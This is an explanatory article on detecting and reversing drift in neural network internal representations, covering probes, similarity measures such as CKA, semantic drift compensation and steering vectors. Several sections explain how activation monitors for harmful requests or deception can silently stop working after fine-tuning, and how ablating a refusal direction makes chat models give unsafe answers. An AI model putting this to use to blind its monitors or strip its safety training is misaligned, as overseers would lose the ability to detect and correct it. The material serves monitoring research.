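# Detecting and reversing unwanted drift in neural network internal representations

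## What it means for a model's internal representations to drift

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations. These calculations use a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. They also produce intermediate numbers that encode information about the input. In a language model, for example, these might encode that a word is a verb or that a request looks dangerous. The way the intermediate numbers encode a piece of information is the network's internal representation of it.

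Further training shifts a model's internal representations, and a long conversation can too. Researchers call this drift when the representations have moved away from a chosen reference state. Drift matters because developers read these representations to catch harmful requests or deception, and edit them to change the model's behaviour. Both practices can go wrong if the representations have changed since someone worked out how to read them. Most of the evidence comes from language models and dates from 2025 and 2026.

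### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. An activation often has thousands of entries, and one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running total. This description goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

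$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Layer $\ell$ receives a vector $h_{\ell-1}$ for each token from the layer below. The attention module (Attn) adds information from other tokens, which gives $h'_\ell$. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately and adds the result. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Because layers only add to it, a researcher can add a vector too, and most monitors and edits operate on it.

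A *direction* is an arrow of length 1 in the same space. Researchers can find one for refusal by averaging the activations on prompts that a model refuses, subtracting the average on prompts that it answers, and scaling the result to length 1. The *projection* of a new activation onto this direction measures how far the activation extends along it. It is the dot product of the two lists of numbers, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once, so any single projection captures only a small part of it.

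A *probe* turns such readings into a detector. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations with known labels. The simplest probe is a direction plus a cutoff. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A monitor in use also needs an *operating point*, the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The AUC depends only on how prompts are ranked, so if every score falls by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, but harmful prompts may no longer reach the threshold.

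A probe finds only the property that its designers trained it to find, but a sparse autoencoder can find properties without labels. It is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Its training penalises both the rebuilding error and heavy use of the dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a *latent*, and many latents respond to something a person can name. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, the model's text shifted towards the bridge. However, Barez and colleagues warn that many latents may play no causal role in what the model does.

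### The linear representation hypothesis

Reading a concept with a dot product makes sense only if the concept lies along a straight line in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts do lie along such lines. Its strong form covers every concept a network uses, and it is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists the counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The weak form covers only some concepts, so no counterexample can refute it.

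Lee and colleagues propose that the claim should name a model, a place in the model, a concept and a set of inputs, because otherwise no test of it can fail. A small network trained on moves in the board game Othello shows how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers first tried linear probes for black and white stones, which were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%, which showed that the network did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by their color.

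The same survey distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. One is that a probe can read a concept from the activations, and the other is that the model uses the concept to produce its output. Probe accuracy supports only the first claim, and supporting the second requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and research on drift mostly takes it as a working assumption. But this research also needs a direction found at one moment to keep its meaning later, which the hypothesis doesn't guarantee. If a linear claim holds only for a particular model and particular inputs, researchers have to test it again after fine-tuning changes the model or a long conversation changes the inputs.

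### Drift and the reference state

Developers usually follow pretraining with *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller dataset, because a pretrained model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a large Llama model that, when asked to complete a sentence about the US president in 2006, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Fine-tuning may use example answers (supervised fine-tuning), human preferences, or tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

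Retraining every weight takes a lot of compute, so many developers use LoRA. The method freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the new weights are $W = W_0 + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds almost 17 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16, where the shorter side of each thin matrix is 16, needs about 131,000. According to *LoRA* (2021), the method can cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, but a correction with few parameters can still change activations substantially.

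*Drift* is a shift of activations away from a *reference state*, whether or not behaviour has changed yet. The reference state is a set of activations measured on a chosen model and chosen inputs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses as its reference the residual stream of the untuned model at layers 7, 13 and 22, measured on 100 held-out examples for each of four tasks, and repeats the measurement after every 400 training samples.

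Researchers measure the shift in several ways, and the choice of measure affects the result. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the distance between the two models' mean activations, which is zero if half the activations move left and half move right by the same amount. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the change in a latent's average strength, which also misses changes that cancel out.

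Measured drift also depends on the choice of inputs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on neutral prompts and on prompts from the domain of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted activations roughly three to five times as far on the in-domain prompts, so a team that checks only neutral prompts will underestimate the drift in that domain.

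Measurement can't determine which state to use as the reference for drift. If a safety-trained chat model is compared with the raw pretrained model, the safety training itself counts as drift. But developers who want to preserve that training would use the finished chat model as the reference, and would count a later fine-tune that removes refusals as drift. Calling drift unwanted therefore requires deciding which model does what its developers intended, and on which inputs. If that decision is poor, even accurately restoring the reference state gives a bad result.

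### Three cases

Further training can shift a model's activations. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned four small chat models on mathematics and programming and used the original chat models as the reference. For each of seven concepts, they measured the gap between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of examples, such as power-seeking and neutral choices. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the gap for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking. For all seven, the change in the gap correlated with a change in behaviour, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value. Drift of this sort is therefore often a sign of changed behaviour, but the correlations don't show that the narrower gap caused the change.

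A conversation can change a model's activations while its weights stay fixed. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction in Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. The researchers then replayed a ready-made conversation about machine consciousness. On questions close to that topic, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences), the readings flipped, so answers that had projected as factual now projected as non-factual. Readings for generic questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, held roughly steady. The reference here is the same model before the conversation starts.

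In the remaining case, the problem lies in the probe. A *frozen probe*, one left unchanged when its model is updated, can misread activations that still carry the information. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, froze them and scored them again after various updates. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, lowered the median AUC by at most 0.006. After LoRA updates, 43% of the comparisons showed a loss of 0.05 or more. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median 98% of the loss, so the information had survived but no longer lay along the direction the old probes read. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning on refusals.

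A single fine-tuning run can change a model's behavior and also make a probe of its representations inaccurate, and a drop in the probe's score could come from either. If the model now behaves badly, it needs correction. But if only the probe is inaccurate, the probe needs to be refitted, and it would be a mistake to edit the model until the old probe's readings looked right again.

### When drift is harmless, and when a monitor misses the change

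A model's internal representations can drift without changing its outputs. Barez and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so one can rotate the whole space without altering the computation. Suppose a rotation $R$ turns every activation $h$ into $Rh$, and every matrix $W$ that reads the stream becomes $WR^\top$. Then $WR^\top Rh = Wh$, and if the parts that write to the stream rotate too, the model's outputs are identical. But nearly every activation has moved, perhaps a long way, so a probe frozen before the rotation may now give meaningless results.

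Whether a rotation of the representations counts as a change depends partly on how change is defined. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations are the same, and they can differ over whether a rotated representation is the same as the original. Real training never produces a clean rotation, but milder versions do occur. Barez and colleagues report that directions keep drifting during training after their meaning has settled, and that a model can keep an algorithm while the components that carry it out change.

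Drift that alters behaviour may also improve it. Elcock and colleagues tracked 60 combinations of model and alignment measure after supervised fine-tuning. Scores rose in 28, fell in 30 and did not change in two, with harm and benefit about equal on average.

Behaviour can also change while the monitored direction does not, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a monitor. Fine-tuning may have altered only the layers after the one the probe reads. Or the model may represent the concept in more than one place, since a direction that steers refusal need not capture everything about how a model refuses. Some of the updates in Duan's tests trained refusal behaviour directly, yet refusal probes were the steadiest of the four types tested, with large losses in only 8% of comparisons, against 57% for probes of private information. A probe that holds up well is therefore weak evidence that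 behaviour has not changed.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In a two-dimensional example, let the reference activation be (5, 5) and the monitored direction be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The projection of the activation onto that direction is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. After some fine-tuning, the activation for the same input is (3, 4), and the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, a drop of 2.

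Adding 2 units back along the direction restores the monitor's earlier reading but not the original activation. Two times (0.6, 0.8) is (1.2, 1.6), and adding that to (3, 4) gives (4.2, 5.6). Its projection is 4.2 × 0.6 + 5.6 × 0.8 = 7, the same as before. The original activation was (5, 5), so the repaired one is off by (−0.8, 0.6), a distance of 1.

That last unit is at right angles to the monitored direction, so the projection doesn't measure it. The original shift was 2 units along the direction and 1 unit across it, and the edit reversed only the first part. The sideways part can also be larger than 1 unit. For example, an activation at (1, 8) also projects to 7 but is 5 units from the reference. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, fixing one projection leaves 4,095 dimensions unconstrained.

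Correcting the monitored projection can leave drift elsewhere in the representation. Whether that remaining drift matters depends on how later layers use it, which the projection does not measure. Similarly, a behavioural score can recover while the representation remains changed. Elcock and colleagues saw some behaviours, including sycophancy, worsen early in fine-tuning and then partly recover, while the activations moved further from the reference at every checkpoint.

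## 2016 to 2021: measuring how far representations move

Detecting drift requires measuring how far a representation has moved. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers developed two kinds of tools for this. Probes test whether a classifier can predict a chosen property from a layer's activations. Similarity measures compare two sets of activations without requiring researchers to choose a property in advance. Researchers still use both, though the two can give opposite results for the same change.

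### Linear probes and control tasks

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image-recognition network. For an activation $h_k$ at layer $k$, the probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k + b)$, which gives a probability for each class. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, so the probe doesn't affect the network it measures. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

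This fall occurs because later layers rearrange the information about the image so that a linear classifier can use it, even though they can't contain more of it than earlier layers. Probe accuracy therefore measures how accessible a property is. If a probe refitted after fine-tuning does worse than the original, the property has become harder to read linearly, but the model may still encode it.

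High accuracy is also hard to interpret. The model may never use the property, or the probe may have learned the task by itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Even an untrained network can give good results. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of a digit recogniser cut probe error from 8% to 2%.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe has simply learned the task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also built a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real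 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more powerful probe was barely more accurate, and it could have reached much of that accuracy by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

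*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task allows it only one label, so the best way to solve the task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe was the least selective of those tested when measured with control tasks, while a comparison with randomly initialised models gave the opposite result. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly the labels can be encoded with it, which penalises memorising. Control tasks are still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

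Even a highly selective probe may detect a property that the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes synthetic tests in which probes detected, with high accuracy, a property that was irrelevant to the model's task.

Selectivity also matters when developers refit a monitor after an update. A powerful probe could regain its accuracy by memorising which words tend to appear in harmful prompts, even if the model's representation of harm had degraded. A linear probe is less prone to this but not immune, since it still scored 71.2% on the control task.

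### Comparing whole sets of activations

To compare two representations as a whole, researchers run the same $n$ inputs through both models and stack the activations as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. They usually centre each column by subtracting its mean before comparing the matrices.

Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, starts with a table of the distances between the representations of every pair of inputs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that this table captures which distinctions a representation emphasises. To compare models, researchers make a table for each one and correlate the tables. The size of the table doesn't depend on how many dimensions the activations have, so researchers can even compare a brain recording with a neural network.

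*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) measures how similar two sets of activations are. It first discards the directions with the least variance in each set, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. It then finds linear combinations of the remaining directions that correlate as strongly as possible across the two sets, and averages the correlations. When Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its final state, the layers nearest the input generally settled first.

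The second step of SVCCA ignores any stretching or skewing that a linear transformation can undo. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between representations once they have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. This would happen with a few hundred prompts and a model with 4,096 dimensions. SVCCA avoids the problem only if its first step removes enough directions.

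Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For centred matrices, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. The numerator measures how well two tables of dot products between inputs, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, agree, so linear CKA is closely related to representational similarity analysis.

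"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (2019) tested similarity measures on ten image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. A good measure should rate each layer as most similar to the same layer in another network. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the better of two SVCCA scores did so 15.1% of the time. But on transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

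Orthogonal Procrustes distance is an older measure. It rotates or reflects one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures what remains:

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The best $R$ comes from the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, which gives $R = UV^\top$.

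Each tool ignores certain changes:

| Tool | Changes that leave its score the same |
|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | Movement at right angles to the directions it reads |
| Refitted linear probe | In principle, shifts and any invertible linear transformation |
| Representational similarity analysis with cosine distances | Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling |
| SVCCA | Shifts and invertible linear transformations, if its first step keeps the same directions |
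| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotation and reflection, plus shifts and uniform scaling if researchers centre and normalise the data first |

### Choosing a measure

A small example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that a model represents harmless prompts at $(1,0)$ and harmful ones at $(-1,0)$, and that fine-tuning rotates the space by 90 degrees. The two classes are now at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. With one example of each class as a row,

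$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The numerator of linear CKA is $2^2 = 4$. Both norms in the denominator equal 2, so CKA is $4/(2\times2)=1$, a perfect match. The Procrustes distance is $2+2-2\times2=0$. The distance between mean activations is also zero, since both means are at the origin.

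A frozen probe that reads the first coordinate now gets 0 for every prompt, so its AUC falls from 1 to 0.5, which is chance. A new probe that reads the second coordinate would separate the classes perfectly. If the space had rotated by 180 degrees, the frozen probe would get every prompt wrong, and CKA would still be 1.

CKA can also fall sharply while the frozen probe keeps working. Suppose there are two prompts of each class, and fine-tuning leaves the first coordinate unchanged but spreads out the second, moving the harmless prompts to $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ and the harmful ones to $(-1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$. CKA falls to about 0.11, but the probe still classifies every prompt correctly.

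The right measure therefore depends on what developers need to preserve. If they want an existing monitor to keep working, they need to check its scores in the original coordinates. A measure that ignores rotation is more suitable for checking whether the model still distinguishes the same inputs.

This affects how to read current research, where CKA is "a standard tool" (*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, 2026). *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reasonably treats a fall in CKA against the pretrained model as representational drift. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also treats a CKA of 1 as meaning that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged, but the rotation above is a counterexample. That paper's main CKA result, that later layers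 change most, doesn't depend on this interpretation.

Linear CKA and normalised Procrustes are unaffected by the same changes but weight the rest differently. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components, the directions along which activations vary, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of least variation. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes passed it after they had deleted about 85%, when accuracy had dropped to 70%. CKA reacts late because it depends mostly on the directions of greatest variation, and useful information can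 lie in the others.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether models with more distant representations differed more in ability. Procrustes was the most consistent measure across their language tests. But on two especially hard tests, which used unfamiliar sentences involving antonyms and numbers, no measure had a rank correlation above 0.25 with the difference in accuracy. A small distance on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave as before on unusual ones.

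The choice between CKA and Procrustes matters little for some questions. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), the two measures agreed in all 226 main training runs on whether change increased or decreased with depth.

### Semantic drift compensation

An early attempt to correct for drift came from continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and may lose the ability to do earlier ones. In *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020) studied networks that learn new image classes in batches, without access to the images from earlier batches. These networks turn each image into an *embedding*, a point in a space where similar images lie close together. They then assign the image to the class with the nearest *prototype*, the stored average of that class's embeddings.

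Training on new classes moves the embeddings of the old ones, but the stored prototypes stay put. Without the old images, nobody can recompute the averages. The method estimates how far they have moved from the movement of the new images:

1. Before training on the new task, record the embedding $z_i^{\text{old}}$ of each new image $i$.
2. Train the network, record the embedding $z_i^{\text{new}}$ of the same image, and calculate its movement $\delta_i = z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}}$.
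3. For each old prototype $\mu$, take a weighted average of these movements, giving more weight to images that started near it:

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i^{\text{old}}-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

4. Replace $\mu$ with $\mu+\hat\Delta$, and repeat after every new task.

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At 0.3, the value used for most datasets, an image 0.3 units from the prototype counts about 4.5 times as much as one 0.6 units away. The method assumes that an old class moves like the new images near it, so the estimate has little relevant data behind it when no new images are nearby.

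After six tasks, compensation raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 49.3% on a dataset of bird species and from 29.1% to 35.3% on a dataset of flowers. It also helped when combined with methods that limit drift during training. Adding it to elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.4% on birds and from 79.6% to 83.9% on flowers.

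A network frozen after the first task, and so unable to drift further, scored 50.3% on birds and 76.9% on flowers, better than compensation alone on both. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on two harder datasets, methods that store no old images did not significantly outperform a frozen network. They attribute this partly to the first task containing half of all the classes. Still, much of the benefit on flowers came from limiting drift rather than compensating for it.

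Compensation adjusts the stored prototypes to match the drifted representation and leaves the network unchanged. This restores classification without restoring the old representation, much as developers can repair a frozen probe without changing the model. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) keeps the weighted average and also corrects each class's covariance, which describes how its embeddings spread around the mean.

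### The Geometric Canary

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes a stability score called Shesha for predicting control and detecting drift. The method takes one model's activations on a set of inputs and randomly splits their dimensions into two halves. Each half gives a table of cosine distances between every pair of inputs, and the score is the rank correlation between the two tables, averaged over 30 random splits. A high score means both halves place the inputs in a similar arrangement. A supervised version correlates the model's full distance table with a table recording which inputs share a label.

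Raju measured steerability by training a linear probe on sentence embeddings, pushing the embeddings along the probe's own direction, and recording the largest drop in the probe's accuracy. The supervised score correlated strongly with this measure, at 0.89 across 69 models on synthetic sentences, and at 0.96 and 0.97 across 35 models on two standard language datasets. No model generated text, so these correlations don't show that the score predicts control over what a chatbot writes.

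Simpler measures did almost as well. The Fisher discriminant, which compares the distance between classes with the spread within them, had correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.95. The supervised score still added some information, with partial correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 after controlling for two measures of class separation. The version without labels had a correlation of 0.77 on the synthetic sentences but only 0.10 on real sentiment data, so it is a poor guide to steerability in practice.

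Raju calculates drift differently, by making one distance table for the original model and one for the changed model and subtracting their rank correlation from 1. This is a form of representational similarity analysis, and it ignores rotation. Raju presents sensitivity to rotation as an advantage over CKA. The split-half score is sensitive to rotation, but the drift score would miss the 90-degree rotation, as CKA does. The split-half score also measures something other than similarity. Its correlation with CKA on language data was −0.01 in Raju's earlier paper, *Geometric Stability* (2026).

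The drift score averaged 25.1% across 23 pairs of original and further-trained models, against 12.9% for CKA. The two percentages are on different scales, so the higher one doesn't necessarily mean better detection, although Raju describes it as detecting nearly twice as much change. When Raju added increasing noise to 26 embedding models, the drift score crossed a 5% threshold before CKA in 19 of them and tied with it in the other seven, but this comparison is also affected by the difference in scale. All the measures tracked the resulting loss of accuracy about equally well, with correlations of 0.93 for the drift score and 0.94 for both CKA and Procrustes.

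AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. On small LoRA changes, the AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.990 for the new score, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. The paper also reports that Procrustes raised false alarms in roughly 40% of cases where accuracy had barely changed, against about 7% for both the new score and CKA. Much of that gap comes from where the thresholds were set. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the new score still did better than Procrustes, but by much less, catching 90.2% of the real cases against 85.4%.

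Procrustes's sensitivity to directions of small variation can explain both the high false-alarm rate and the seemingly conflicting good results that Ding and colleagues reported. In the BERT test those directions carried information about sentiment, while in Raju's tests the changes to them were mostly harmless noise. Raju also defined damage as a loss of accuracy on tasks such as sentiment classification, so a model that kept its accuracy but became more likely to answer harmful requests would have counted as undamaged.

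## 2020 to 2024: from reading a direction to editing it

A linear probe identifies a direction in a network's activations, and researchers can also change the activations along that direction. Between 2020 and 2024 they began to do so, first to delete information from a representation and then to change what a language model writes. Most later attempts to reverse drift use the same few operations. Researchers also found in this period that a direction that detects a behaviour well may do little to change it, and this problem remains unsolved.

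### Deleting a property

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), uses probes to erase a property from a network's activations. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then subtracts from every activation the component along the classifier's direction. The classifier then gives every input the same score. Other directions may still carry the property, so the method trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats the subtraction.

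Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for single words. Before the edit, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of editing, linear accuracy fell to 49.3%, about chance, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. Chance accuracy from a linear classifier after an edit is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone.

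The learned directions also worked better than directions picked by hand. Removing ten learned directions cut a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, the differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she", cut it only to 80.7%.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that a single projection, along the line between the average male and average female embeddings, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection and disturbed other relations between words less. The difference between two averages later became the standard steering vector.

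### Steering a model while it writes

In 2023 several groups began to edit activations during text generation. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) began by testing the language model LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate at recognising true answers than the model was at giving them, suggesting that the model encoded information it did not use.

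Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention module, and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. As the model generated text, they shifted the output of each selected head by $\alpha\sigma\theta$, where $\theta$ is the truthful direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. But a model can avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", and they found a tradeoff between truthfulness and helpfulness.

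Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a direction without a probe in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued a different prompt. Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

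A single pair of prompts also differs in ways unrelated to the intended concept. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which appeared two months earlier, presented reading and controlling representations as two parts of one research programme, with honesty as its main example.

### The difference of means

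To build a steering vector, researchers collect $n$ pairs of contrasting examples. In a common format, both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't. Let $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ be the two activations at the answer token. The aim is to find one vector $r$ that carries the negative activations as close as possible to their positive partners, so $r$ should minimise

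$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert a_i^- + r - a_i^+\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives

$$r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i^+-a_i^-)=\mu^+-\mu^-$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average positive and negative activations. Since only the averages matter, the examples don't need to come in pairs. Random differences between the two groups shrink as $n$ grows, but systematic ones remain. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are also longer than the harmless ones, then $r$ will partly encode length.

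Let $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$ be the same vector scaled to length 1. The two basic edits to an activation $h$ are

$$h_{\text{add}}=h+\alpha r,\qquad h_{\text{abl}}=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Addition moves the activation a fixed distance along the direction, or the opposite way if $\alpha$ is negative. Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction.

Suppose harmful prompts have activations $(5,3)$ and $(3,7)$, with mean $(4,5)$, and harmless ones have $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, with mean $(1,1)$. The difference between the means is $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. A new activation $h=(2,1)$ has a projection onto $\hat r$ of $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$. Adding $r$ once gives $(5,5)$, with a projection of 7. Ablation instead subtracts $2\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.2,1.6)$ and gives $(0.8,-0.6)$, with a projection of 0.

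Another activation, $(4,5)$, starts with a projection of 6.4. Addition raises it to 11.4, so the two projections stay 4.4 apart, while ablation sets both to 0. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises addition for ignoring how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same shift can be too weak for one input and too strong for another.

Ablation also corrects drift imperfectly, because it sets the projection to zero and the reference value is usually not zero. In the example, the harmless prompts have an average projection of 1.4, so ablation leaves an activation's projection below the harmless average. Returning $h$ to that average requires adding back $1.4\,\hat r$ after ablation, which gives $(1.64,0.52)$. Activation capping, from January 2026, changes an activation only if its projection falls outside a permitted range.

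### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applied both edits to refusal, using the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions as the direction. The chat models tested normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The paper concluded that one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

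Later work reproduced the effect but questioned whether only one direction produces it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. The directions were geometrically distinct, but adding any of them had a similar effect, increasing refusal of both the intended requests and harmless ones. Ablation showed that several components of refusal remained.

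*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two further complications from 2025. One research team found families of directions that can each control refusal. Another found separate directions for refusing and for recognising harm, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training) stops it from refusing. So if fine-tuning weakens refusal, the model's representation of harm may still be intact.

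### Choosing the layer, token and strength

The formulas leave three choices open, which researchers mostly settle by trial. One is which layer to edit. In the wedding test, the vector worked at the first layer, worked best around layer 6, and became less effective after that. Early layers mainly encode words and grammar, while an edit in a late layer can influence only the little computation that remains. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer of two chat models on separate validation data. The best layer was much the same for many behaviours, so they used layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 14B throughout.

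Researchers usually add a vector at one layer, since the residual stream carries it forward. The refusal work ablated its direction at every layer because later layers can write the removed component back. Methods differ more in which tokens they edit. Turner and colleagues edited only some positions in the prompt, whereas contrastive activation addition edits every position after the prompt, so it keeps influencing the answer as it grows.

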